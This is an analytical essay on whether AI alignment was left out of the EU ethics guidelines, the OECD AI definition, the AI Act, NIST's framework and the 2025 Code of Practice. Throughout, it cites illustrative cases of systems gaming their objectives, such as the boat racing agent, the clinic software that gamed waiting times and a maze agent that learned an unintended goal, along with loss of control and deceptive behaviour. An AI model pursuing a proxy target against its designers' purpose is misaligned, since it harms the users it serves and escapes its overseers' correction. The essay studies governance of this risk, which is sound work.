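The draft of the Guidelines' assessment list already came close to parts of the process duty. In it, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI asked whether an organisation had planned a "stop button" for self-learning systems, and whether it had a strategy to test that its products meet "goals, purposes and intended applications". Both questions stayed in the final text with slight rewording.

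| Part of the model clauses | Closest question in the draft list | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Record the intended result | Who or what may benefit, and has the provider specified the usage scenarios? | What would count as success for those people |
| Record the optimised objective | How did the provider build and train the system, and with what data? | The number that the system is trying to raise or lower |
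| Test for a gap | Is there a strategy to test that products meet their goals and purposes? | Any measure other than the target itself |
| Keep the means to correct | Is there a stop button, and a tested fall-back plan? | Little |
| Repeat the assessment | None of its own, but the introduction calls for continuous testing | Events that trigger a new assessment |

The question on goals and purposes is the most important of these. Because it mentions purposes, a thoughtful manager at the video service might have looked past the target and cited the satisfaction survey. A less thoughtful one would have cited the rise in watch time, and the clinic would have cited its average of nine days. The question doesn't explain that a system can meet its goal and still defeat its purpose. It also appears under reliability and reproducibility, among questions on whether tests give the same result each time,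 which makes it more natural to read it as asking only whether the system meets its target.

Elsewhere in the draft, the members defined safety as ensuring that a system "will indeed do what it is supposed to do" without harming people, resources or the environment. Taken literally, this covers the everyday form of alignment, but the questions under safety are about risks, misuse and physical injury. Someone at the clinic answering them would have considered whether the booking software could hurt anyone, but not how it counted waiting times.

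The stop button has the same limit as other forms of human oversight, because a report of 12% more viewing would give a manager no reason to press it. The draft's fall-back questions are more useful because they ask an organisation to set thresholds in advance for results it would find unacceptable. These could have included a threshold for reported satisfaction, although the members' only example of a socially unacceptable result was bias.

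The process duty would therefore have added perhaps two questions to a list of several dozen: what number does the system optimise, and what evidence, other than that number, shows that the system serves its purpose? Neither question requires an opinion on general AI. The Guidelines lost less by omitting them than a critic might suppose, since a good auditor could work from the questions already there. But the two questions would have been easy to add, and the argument that alignment was too vague to ask about does not apply to them.

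The members could also have tested such questions. According to the European Commission, organisations that tried out the list in the second half of 2019 could answer a survey, give a detailed interview or send suggestions through an online forum. If companies had found the questions on objectives confusing, the group could have dropped them from the revised list, so a trial question would have been a much smaller commitment than an eighth requirement. The group never put the questions to organisations, so how they would have responded is unknown.

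### The argument from explainability

The expert group required explainability, the ability to describe how a system reaches its decisions, before the methods for it were ready. The draft made it part of the transparency requirement and said that ordinary people should be able to understand how an algorithm arrived at a decision with a significant impact on their lives. A few pages later, the members conceded that explaining the behaviour of neural networks was "still an open challenge". A defender of the Guidelines might argue that even a good process clause on alignment should have waited for more mature research, but would then need to explain why explainability did not have to wait.

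They acknowledged that training sets a network's parameters to numbers that people find hard to connect with its results, and that a small change in the data can make a system confuse a school bus with an ostrich. They also wrote that, in general, some of their technical methods existed, others needed improvement and others did not exist yet. They evidently thought that a requirement could come before the means of meeting it and encourage people to develop those means.

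If explainability and alignment both mattered for trust and both lacked mature methods, then immature methods can't justify the group's decision to require explainability but leave out alignment. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that alignment belonged on the list. There may have been other reasons to leave it out, and the group could also have resolved the inconsistency by dropping explainability.

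Explainability was more mature than alignment in some respects. It had its own research field (XAI), and some older kinds of software, such as systems that follow written rules, could already give reasons for their decisions. Nobody could certify a neural network's goals even roughly. This difference is a reason not to impose an outcome duty on alignment, but only a weak objection to the process duty, whose main test is to compare two measurements, as companies running product trials already did every week. If anything, it was easier in 2019 to find out that a recommender raised viewing and lowered satisfaction than to explain why it had suggested a particular video.

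The best reply is that explainability answered harms people could already see. Software was helping to decide who got a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and people it turned down couldn't find out why or challenge the decision. Explainability also had a basis in law, since EU data protection rules had required organisations since May 2018 to give people meaningful information about the logic behind some fully automated decisions. The evidence for misalignment was a video game agent that drove its boat in circles. A committee with nine months to write its guidelines can reasonably put documented harm first, even when the remedy is imperfect.

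But the visibility of a harm depends on who can notice it as well as on its size. Someone who is refused a loan knows about it and can complain. The viewers of the invented service spend six more minutes a day on videos and enjoy them a little less, but hardly any of them will connect this with a software change. The clinic's patients blamed a busy surgery. Harm from a wrong target tends to be spread thinly over many people, and often only a comparison that the provider never made would reveal it. Waiting for visible harm before introducing an alignment duty is therefore counterproductive, because the duty is what would make such harm visible.

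The expert group had also noticed some of this harm under another name. Its draft warned that "extreme" personalisation might steer people's choices through manipulative nudging. The members seem to have pictured a company that wants to manipulate people, but software told only to increase viewing can do the same without anyone intending it. Asking what the recommender optimises would have helped in both cases.

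Visible harms were a good reason to give explainability more space and a higher rank than alignment, and a fair reason not to make alignment a full requirement on the evidence of early 2019. They were a much less convincing reason to leave out the two questions, which would have added only a few lines to a list the group was about to test anyway.

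## The OECD definition that assumed people set an AI system's goals

The OECD based its definition of AI on the premise that people set a system's goals. That definition determines what the OECD's AI principles apply to, whereas the EU expert group's similar premise, that engineers "precisely specify" the targets of current AI, was in a contested paragraph that nobody had to rely on. In their May 2019 Recommendation, the OECD governments defined an AI system as "a machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", influence real or virtual surroundings through its predictions, recommendations or decisions. They removed "human-defined" in November 2023.

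### No place for a goal that nobody chose

Under the 2019 wording, people set the objective and the machine produces the output. This covers a system that serves its objective badly, but not an objective that forms inside the system during training. Hubinger and colleagues, for instance, imagined a maze program that may learn a goal no human defined, heading for anything red instead of for doors. Someone using the OECD's terms would have to say that the program's objective is to reach doors and that it makes poor decisions. They would then look for a fault in its navigation, even though the navigation works perfectly.

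The clinic's appointment software fits the definition better, because its managers did set a target. But "human-defined objectives" could mean either the target they set or the purpose they had in mind.

The wording came from a group of more than 50 experts, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. In its summary of their report, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, the OECD highlights a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life. Both also appear in the OECD's *The technical landscape*, a chapter of a book published in June 2019. The experts based their view of AI on a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and they took a system's objectives as given. In their description, sensors collect data, an "operational logic" turns the data into outputs that serve those objectives, and actuators act on the environment.

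Russell has since called this way of thinking a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that researchers took a definition of intelligence that suits humans, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and applied it to machines, which are not. He also thinks people can seldom specify objectives completely and correctly.

The OECD's experts wanted a description that would hold in both the short and long term, but the phrase about objectives lasted four and a half years.

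### What the OECD's 2019 book had on goals

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) gives some idea of what the organisation meant by safety at the time. Its pages on robustness and safety cover product rules, liability, driverless cars and attacks, such as altering a photograph imperceptibly so that a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon. They do not discuss systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. The chapter's more than 100 references do not include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had come out three years earlier.

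In the chapter's six steps for managing risk, an organisation defines the system's objectives, identifies the people affected, assesses the risks, chooses ways to reduce them, carries these out and monitors the results. The steps don't include checking whether the objective was the right one. The experts' account of a system's life is a little better because it includes monitoring for unintended as well as intended effects. A thorough manager at the clinic could have found the missing callers that way.

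The book comes closest to discussing alignment in its pages on transparency, where the OECD describes an approach called optimisation transparency. An organisation would declare what a system is optimised for, instead of explaining its inner workings, and others would measure its results. The declaration would acknowledge that optimisation is imperfect and involves trade-offs, and "critical constraints" such as safety and fairness would limit the optimisation. Public debate and politics would help decide what systems should be optimised for.

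Such a declaration is half of the process duty described earlier. If the clinic had announced that its software minimised the time between booking and appointment, a receptionist might have spotted the loophole. The OECD took the idea from a January 2018 essay, so it was available in time, but the governments left it out of their transparency principle in 2019 and again when they revised the text in 2024. Under that principle, organisations should help people understand AI systems and challenge their results, but they need not state what a system optimises.

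### The 2023 revision and the four kinds of objective

The governments changed the definition on 8 November 2023. An AI system is now one that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. In explaining the change, the OECD cites a scientific consensus that objectives may be implicit, for instance when a system can learn new ones. One example is ChatGPT, whose developers did not explicitly program its objectives. It acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback, a method that grew out of the backflip experiments of 2017.

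The OECD's driverless car examples also show how far its thinking had moved. In 2019 its experts illustrated "a given set of objectives" with a driverless car that has to travel between two places safely and as fast as possible. In 2023 the OECD used driverless cars to illustrate implicit objectives. A car may follow traffic rules that exist to protect lives, although no one has programmed it with the objective of protecting lives.

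On 5 March 2024 the OECD published an explanatory memorandum on the new definition. The memorandum sorts objectives into four kinds, which can overlap. *What is AI?*, an OECD post about the memorandum, gives examples of each. The OECD does not discuss the failures in the last column of the table below.

| Kind of objective | Example | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and human-defined | A game-playing program with a formula to maximise | The formula rewards something other than good play, as in the boat race |
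| Implicit in rules | A driving system with the rule to stop at red lights, whose designers want it to avoid accidents | The traffic lights are broken and no rule covers the case |
| Implicit in training data | A language model trained to imitate human writing | The writing contains aims that the developers did not notice |
| Not fully known in advance | A recommender that gradually learns each user's preferences from feedback | The feedback is a poor guide to what the user values |

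The 2019 wording describes only the first kind well. It fits the third kind worst because, as the OECD acknowledges, the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data". If the engineer doesn't know, a company has to test how its system behaves to show that it has the right goal, because the instructions it gave can't show this.

In the OECD's red-light example, the system contains the rule but not its designers' aim of avoiding accidents. The example requires no assumptions about superintelligence or consciousness. The clinic had a similar gap between its software's target and its managers' purpose. The maze program went wrong differently, because its written objective matched what its designers wanted but it learned another one in training. That puts it closer to the language model in the table.

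The OECD is clearer about what happens after release. A system that keeps learning may invalidate the assurances its provider gave at the start. The provider would then have to vouch for every future version under all the data the system might receive, which the OECD considers much harder than vouching for a system that stays the same. It suggests building automated tests into the learning process, for example to keep a system certified as fair from becoming biased later. This is a good argument for a duty to review systems after release, and it applies to a system's goals as much as to its fairness.

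### The power to override, repair and decommission

The governments revised the principles themselves on 3 May 2024. The principle on robustness, security and safety had contained a general demand for safe systems and paragraphs on traceability and risk management. The OECD moved those two paragraphs to the principle on accountability. In their place, it added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or exhibits "undesired behaviour".

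That phrase is broader than "malfunction". A system can work exactly as its engineers built it to and still do something nobody wants, so the provision applies to the clinic's software and to the boat going round in circles. The provision also gives an organisation something definite to prepare, which an auditor could ask to see demonstrated.

However, like the stop button in the EU group's assessment list, the provision offers a remedy for misalignment only once someone has noticed the behaviour. It does not require anyone to look for misalignment. The governments also did not say whose wishes decide what is undesired, and they qualified the provision with "as appropriate".

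The revision is better evidence that reviewing a text is useful. In 2019 the governments instructed a named committee to report within five years on whether the Recommendation was still relevant. The committee did so, and while preparing the report it noticed that the definition was out of date and had it corrected first. The EU expert group called for "regular assessments" but set no deadline and put no one in charge. The OECD's next report is due by May 2029, but after that the governments require one only every ten years, which is a long interval for a text whose central definition needed correcting in less than five.

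The OECD has since paid more attention to advanced AI. Its 2019 chapter on the technology set general AI aside as a possible longer-term development, but a later chapter examines the risks that foresight experts expect from future systems. In November 2024 the OECD published a report on such risks, which include people developing and using AI with too little regard for safety, according to DataGuidance's *International*. The OECD has also worked on putting the principles into practice. It has written guidance for multinational companies on identifying and dealing with harm from the AI they build, supply or use. Its *AI Risk & Accountability* page has posts from 2026 on a toolkit for governments (June) and a five-step plan for closing gaps in how AI is evaluated (September).

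### Whether the old wording did harm

The phrase spread beyond the OECD. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission defined an AI system as software that uses certain listed techniques and can generate outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives", as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission* reported. The final Act of 2024 uses "explicit or implicit objectives" instead. The OECD changed its definition when it did partly to match the rules then under discussion in the EU and Japan.

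Read strictly, the old wording could have created a loophole. A company might have argued that its chatbot was not an AI system because it had learned its objectives from data and no human had defined them. There is no sign that this happened. The OECD's Recommendation is not legally binding, so nobody needed a loophole, and the Commission's proposal never became law in that form. The OECD said it changed the wording to be technically accurate, to reflect the rise of generative AI and to match other rules. It did not mention any system that the old wording had excluded.

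The argument would probably have failed anyway. The old definition required only that a system "can" produce outputs for human-defined objectives, and a chatbot does that when it answers a user's question. Its developers also chose the formula they trained it to optimize, even if they did not choose everything it learned.

The memorandum contains a stronger defence of the old wording. According to the OECD, the setting of a system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began its development, even if the objectives are implicit. In that loose sense all objectives are human-defined, and the 2019 text was incomplete rather than wrong. This principle is useful for deciding who is responsible, because under it a company can't blame the machine for choosing its own goals, an excuse the opponents of electronic persons had wanted to prevent.

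But we can know who started the training without knowing what the system learned. The maze program got its goal because its programmers painted every door red, but they would still be surprised to see it head for a red chair. The OECD adds that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and some set objectives for other systems. The more steps there are between the person and the goal, the harder it is to predict the system's behavior from the person's intentions.

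The old wording may also have done harm by influencing what drafters looked for. If people define the objectives, the source of a system's objective seems settled, and a drafter can move on to whether the system pursues it safely and fairly. The six steps for managing risk follow this pattern. But it is hard to show that the definition caused it, because the Brussels group made the same assumption in a separate text. The OECD also used the phrase inconsistently. Its experts left out "human-defined" when describing the operational logic in the same chapter, and Goos and Savona's *The governance of artificial intelligence* quotes a version of the definition, dated there to 2019, that has only "a given set of objectives". Given this inconsistency, the phrase probably did not guide anyone's work.

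A better definition in 2019 would probably not have produced an alignment requirement, and the 2024 revision is rough evidence for this. When they made that revision, the governments had accepted for six months that a system's objectives might be implicit, and the memorandum had warned that engineers might not know what those objectives were. The governments still added no duty to find out what a system optimises or to compare that with the system's purpose. The old phrase reflected an assumption that many drafters shared, and its main harm was that it gave them no reason to question that assumption.

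## Whether the omission caused the AI Act's gap for general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and EU lawmakers did not agree on any until December 2023. On the evidence, the kind of law the Commission chose is a more likely cause of this gap than the 2019 Guidelines' omission of alignment, even though the Commission drew the proposal's main requirements from those Guidelines.

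### A law that starts from the product's use

The European Commission decided to regulate AI much as the EU regulates toys and medical devices. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposed AI Act explains that whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as in existing product safety law.

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, illustrate this kind of law with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer must meet one European standard if it sells the fabric for roads and another if it sells it for dams, even if the fabric is identical.

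Under the proposal, software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, so its provider had duties on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A provider of similar software for sorting holiday photos had hardly any duties, because they depended on the software's intended purpose, which was the use the provider described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The intended purpose also determined how accurate a high-risk system had to be and how long the provider had to keep logs. Tests did not need to go beyond what that purpose required.

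This scheme made no provision for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Like GPT-2, it could do several tasks that its developers had not specifically trained it to do. A company that built GPT-3 into a tool for ranking job applicants would have been the provider of a high-risk system. That company would have been responsible for the data and accuracy of a model it had not trained and could not inspect, while OpenAI would have had no duties for the model.

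The Commission knew its list of high-risk uses would become outdated, so it reserved the power to extend it. But it could only add uses within areas fixed in advance, such as employment or policing, so this power would not have covered a model with no specific use. The officials had thought about machines that generate text and images. They included "content" among the outputs of an AI system and wanted people to disclose realistic fakes, but they made no rules for the models that generate such content.

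### How lawmakers filled the gap

Many accounts explain the gap by pointing to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, recalls in an interview with Samila in *Artificial intelligence in Europe* that the proposal had no rules on foundation models (large general-purpose models). He says the Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, added some after ChatGPT emerged. Boine and Rolnick similarly write that policymakers realised after ChatGPT's release that the Act had a significant gap.

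The Council's papers show that governments had noticed the problem a year earlier.

| Date | Text | Treatment of models or systems without one intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Exempt until someone gives them a purpose |
| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Some duties if they may serve a high-risk use |
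| December 2022 | Council's position | Commission to adapt the duties later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on foundation models themselves |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Duties on all general-purpose models, with more for those that pose systemic risk |

The first response to the gap was a draft that would have written it into the law. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, described the draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Whoever specified a purpose for a general-purpose system and put it on the market for that purpose would count as its provider. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying explanation that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would not in itself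 create any duties.

France reversed this when it took over the chair. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), France deleted the exemption and gave some duties to providers of general-purpose systems that others might put to a high-risk use. The governments agreed their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. They left the Commission to adapt the duties through later decisions, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported, an arrangement already in earlier drafts. ChatGPT made the issue urgent, but the governments had been working on it since 2021.

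The Parliament went further in June 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Parliament's position as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. MEPs wanted developers to identify risks and test models early, whatever their eventual use. They also wanted foundation models to have "corrigibility", the openness to correction and shutdown that IEEE had recommended in 2016. This was probably the closest any version of the Act came to making part of alignment a binding requirement, but negotiators dropped the word from the final text.

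On 28 November 2023 Spain, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It proposed duties for every general-purpose model and extra ones for models with systemic risk. It suggested that a model could be placed in the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The negotiators reached a deal ten days later. The final Act sets the training threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of what Spain had suggested.

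The resulting rules are in Articles 51 to 55. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models pose systemic risk. Article 53 sets out the duties for all general-purpose models, mainly on documentation and copyright. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

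None of these articles requires a model's goals to be aligned with anyone's intentions. *Recital 110*, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, which explain the law but create no duties, does mention alignment. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the systemic risks identified by "international approaches". The phrase about alignment appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU had endorsed at a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. Alignment thus came into the Act from a diplomatic statement then five weeks old, and the Brussels Guidelines had no part in it.

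### What the Commission took from the 2019 list

The Commission's own account gives some reason to blame the 2019 omission. Its officials wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines", which more than 350 organisations had tried out. If the guidelines' seven requirements became law, an eighth on goal alignment might have too, although the officials did not simply copy the list.

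| Requirement in the Guidelines | Counterpart in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and security |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality and governance; privacy mostly left to existing law |
| Transparency | Information for users |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly covered by the data rules; accessibility and diverse development teams left to voluntary codes |
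| Societal and environmental well-being | Environmental sustainability left to voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Documentation, record-keeping and assessment before sale |

The example of environmental well-being shows that inclusion in the expert group's requirements was not enough to make something law. Unlike alignment, it was part of a requirement, nobody thought it was science fiction, and engineers could measure aspects of it, such as the electricity a data centre uses. Officials even listed environmental protection among the fundamental rights that AI could affect, but they still left environmental well-being to codes of conduct that companies could adopt or ignore.

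The officials do not give a reason for this choice. They probably kept the requirements that an assessor could check in a particular product before sale and that bore directly on health, safety or fundamental rights. Alignment might have had a more direct bearing on these than the environment did, since a medical system that pursues the wrong target can injure someone. But it might have been harder to assess, because nobody could certify a neural network's goals. The check shows that alignment could have been on the list and still been left out of the law, but not that it would have been.

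The later treatment of the environment better supports the view that listing a subject matters. In its November 2023 compromise, Spain asked the other governments whether codes of practice for the most capable models could cover energy consumption. The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy a model uses. The 2019 list may have helped keep the subject under discussion, but by 2023 the electricity used by large models was a public issue in its own right.

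The Commission also set aside other advice from the same experts. In June 2019 they had recommended a precautionary approach to AI with unacceptable risks. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung (2025) report that the Commission ignored this suggestion altogether in its White Paper of February 2020. After much criticism, it proposed banning some practices in 2021. The Commission evidently chose which of the group's recommendations to follow.

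### Why product safety law left models out

The product safety account explains why the Act missed general-purpose models in particular. A law that assigns duties by intended purpose will miss models that have none, however good its list of requirements. It also explains why lawmakers found the gap awkward to fix, a task Boine and Rolnick compare to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

The Commission had legal reasons for choosing this model. The EU can pass laws only where its treaties give it the power, and the AI Act rests mainly on the power to keep the single market working. Common safety standards for products are a typical use of that power. A general law on how companies may train models would have been a less familiar use of it, though not necessarily impossible.

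Boine and Rolnick add that people's picture of AI had changed. In April 2018 the Commission still described AI as systems that act with some autonomy to achieve specific goals. Public debate then turned to statistical tools such as COMPAS, which American courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend and which was one of the few concrete examples of harm in the White Paper. A formula with half a dozen variables does no harm until a judge relies on it, so regulating its use makes sense. The Commission generalised from such tools to all AI just as they were becoming less typical of it.

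The Commission's White Paper, published four months before GPT-3 appeared, fixed this approach by proposing to judge risk by sector and intended use. Boine and Rolnick call the result path dependence, meaning that an earlier decision limits later ones even after circumstances have changed.

The public consultation on the White Paper was unlikely to change the approach. *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2022) analysed 1,216 responses and concluded that the Commission relied mainly on a strategy it already had. About 38% of respondents agreed that new rules should focus on high-risk applications, 27% disagreed and 18% had another opinion. Respondents were also asked which applications or uses worried them most, and their answers included autonomous weapons, facial recognition and recruitment tools. That question would not have been easy to answer for someone worried about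 a model that wasn't built for a particular use.

### Lobbying and industrial policy

Companies that train models had an obvious reason to want duties placed on uses: if the firm that builds a hiring tool carries the responsibility, the firm that trained the underlying model avoids most of the cost. But lobbying on this point could have caused the original gap only if it took place before April 2021, and the public record from that period shows broader pressure. Businesses and their associations sent 352 of the 1,215 contributions that the Commission counted in its consultation, and respondents mostly wanted a narrow definition of AI. A narrow definition would have reduced the scope of the law, but asking for one is different from asking for an exemption for general-purpose models.

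The evidence of industry pressure is much better for the period when lawmakers were trying to close the gap. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The Commission's proposal also tied risk to use, and OpenAI wanted to keep that approach.

National governments took a similar position in late 2023. France, Germany and Italy did not support Spain's approach to foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. In a joint paper that Reuters obtained that November, the three argued that the risks lay in applications rather than the technology itself, and preferred codes of conduct for foundation models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with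 the American laboratories. Governments that wanted home-grown models had a reason to oppose rules on models even without lobbying.

Lobbying and industrial policy therefore help explain why the gap took so long to fix and why the final duties are modest. They are a much weaker explanation for the gap in the Commission's proposal, since the product safety model would have produced it anyway. Earlier lobbying may have left no public record, though, and companies may have favoured the product safety model partly because it suited them.

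### The American framework

The United States is a rough test of these explanations. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework*, which Congress had asked it to write. The framework is voluntary. Any organisation can apply it to any AI system, and it does not assign duties by risk class.

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. They are close to the European ones and don't include alignment, although NIST had no product safety law to fit the list into. Product safety law therefore can't be the general reason drafters leave alignment out.

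NIST also had less trouble with general-purpose models, publishing a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 without having to rebuild its framework first. The American and European lists both omitted alignment, but only the European law had this gap, which suggests that sorting systems by purpose caused it. The comparison is limited because a voluntary text is much easier to extend than a law. NIST had also compared its list with those of the OECD and the EU, so its omission was not independent of theirs.

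Some commenters on NIST's drafts had asked for something close to alignment. The Future of Life Institute wanted NIST to address extreme risks, general-purpose systems and the "loyalty" of AI, meaning whether a system serves its user. An assistant that recommends a hotel because the hotel pays the assistant's maker would be disloyal. Loyalty is narrower than alignment, but the video service that sacrifices its users' satisfaction for longer viewing would be neither loyal nor aligned. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that organisations include catastrophic risks and unintended uses in their assessments.

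NIST accepted some of this. It advised organisations to stop developing or using a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage them. It did not add loyalty to its characteristics of trustworthy AI, but it did ask organisations to determine whether a system "achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives". If the clinic's managers had checked the purpose and the objective separately, they would have found that their appointment software achieved only the objective.

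The April 2024 draft of NIST's supplement on generative AI included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under a risk called human-AI configuration, along with deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In the final version three months later, the definition of that risk covers only people's reactions to AI, such as relying on it too much or becoming emotionally attached to it. None of the twelve risks in the final version has a heading about a system's goals.

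As in Brussels in 2019, NIST's drafters placed misalignment inside a broader item and lost it when they shortened that item. NIST may have wanted a tidier definition, since misaligned goals and emotional attachment are an odd pair. But it could have given misalignment its own heading, and by 2024 the subject was no longer obscure.

### What participants and scholars say in hindsight

Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024 and has since become a critic of the law he drafted. In an interview with Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he recalls that most of the requirements for high-risk systems followed the latest thinking at the time. This gives the inheritance explanation some support, because alignment would have been part of that thinking if the 2019 texts had featured it prominently. He also complains that some policymakers gave too much weight to extreme, hypothetical risks,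 so he would probably not have been impressed by an alignment requirement that came with warnings about self-improving machines.

Mazzini now thinks the Act is too broad. In the second part of the interview, he tells Spence that he would regulate sector by sector, starting with a few clear high-risk uses. This might have produced better rules for hiring or credit scoring, but it would not have helped with general-purpose models, which have no sector for the same reason that they have no intended purpose.

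Smuha and Yeung criticise the Act from the other direction. They think the Commission treated AI as a stand-alone product, like a toy or a fertiliser, when it is part of a larger system of people and institutions. They object that companies may judge for themselves whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and that providers of the most capable models may evaluate their own models. They also consider the training-compute threshold rather arbitrary, because a model below it can still pose systemic risks. In their view, the provisions added for general-purpose models kept the weaknesses of the original design.

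Smuha coordinated the expert group and Yeung was a member, so they are not neutral about it, but they are cautious in judging its influence. The group recommended new legal safeguards in June 2019, and a few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised a law on AI. Smuha and Yeung write that we will never know whether the recommendations were a catalyst.

Mazzini thinks the Act requires too much of companies and the two scholars think it requires too little, but all three agree with Boine and Rolnick that its main problems lie in its basic structure. None of them names the absence of alignment from the 2019 list as a cause.

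### What an eighth requirement would have changed

If the expert group had listed alignment in 2019 and the Commission had made it a duty two years later, the duty would have applied only to high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses did not include the clinic's appointment software or video recommenders. It did include hiring tools, so the provider of one might have had to check whether software trained to predict which applicants managers liked also found people who did the job well. That would have been a real improvement, but it would not have created any duties for GPT-3.

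An alignment requirement might still have shifted attention from uses to models. A system's goals come from its training, so anyone who asks what those goals are has to look at how its developers trained it. An official who asked this about GPT-3 would have found that, like GPT-2, it had no single intended result, which would have exposed the weakness in the proposal.

The treatment of robustness makes this less likely. Like alignment, robustness is a property of the trained system, and it was on the list from the start. The Commission still tied it to use by requiring systems to have a level of accuracy and robustness appropriate "in the light of their intended purpose". Officials would almost certainly have added the same words to an alignment requirement, where they would have fitted even better because alignment compares what a system does with what someone intends. An alignment requirement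 might therefore have made the law more dependent on intended purpose.

The Commission also adopted part of the process duty without having alignment on its list. An annex to the 2021 proposal required providers of high-risk systems to document what a system "is designed to optimise for", which is close to the first of the two questions that the expert group could have added to its assessment list. In November 2023 Spain proposed the same wording for general-purpose models, and also wanted developers to describe any work on "alignment and finetuning". The Commission therefore had the question in 2021, but it did not reach general-purpose models until lawmakers had decided to regulate models at all.

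In June 2023 the Parliament tried to apply the 2019 list to models. It proposed an article under which everyone who develops or uses AI systems or foundation models would make their best efforts to follow six general principles, taken from the expert group's seven requirements. The Parliament would very likely have included alignment if it had been on the list. But the negotiators removed the article. Recital 27 of the final Act includes all seven requirements only as non-binding principles, which should shape the design and use of AI models "when possible" and serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. An eighth requirement would most likely have added only a few words to that recital.

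Lawmakers in a hurry copy language that governments have already accepted, as they did with the phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, and they could have copied an alignment clause from 2019 in the same way. That might have given them a definition of alignment in December 2023, with several years of comments on how to test it, although a clause as vague as recital 110 would have added little.

The group's call for regular assessments of long-term concerns had a better chance of exposing the gap early. GPT-3 appeared the month the consultation on the White Paper closed, and a month before the expert group's mandate ended. Someone responsible for such an assessment that summer could have compared a model that performed many tasks with a planned law that relied on a system's intended use. The Commission would then have had nine months to act on the findings before it published its proposal.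 It might still have proposed the same law, since the Slovenian draft of November 2021 shows that a government could understand the problem and prefer an exemption.

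## What the EU's 2025 Code of Practice requires on alignment

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce the risks, but gives little detail on how. The European Commission asked independent experts to supply that detail in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which it published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, which is the part that concerns alignment. Companies that follow this chapter have to consider misalignment before they put a model on the market.

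Two of the three chairs had dealt with the subject before. Yoshua Bengio was an early signatory of the Asilomar Principles. Marietje Schaake, as a member of the European Parliament in 2016, had tried to delete a warning that humanity might lose control of AI. Nine years later she helped lead work on the Code, which makes loss of control one of four risks every provider has to assess. We can't tell whether she changed her mind, but EU policymakers clearly took the subject more seriously by then.

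### Where alignment appears

The other three risks are attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large groups or powerful people. Loss of control means people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The experts list several ways this could happen, beginning with misalignment with human intent or values.

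An appendix lists ten "propensities", meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The first is misalignment with human intent, in other words a failure of goal alignment. Misalignment with human values is a separate entry.

The same list includes discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and "hallucination", which means presenting invented facts as true. The EU expert group's 2018 draft put alignment beside conscious machines, whereas the Code puts it among faults that most chatbot users have encountered. The Code still includes self-improvement, the subject of the expert group's footnote 20, among the possible causes of losing control.

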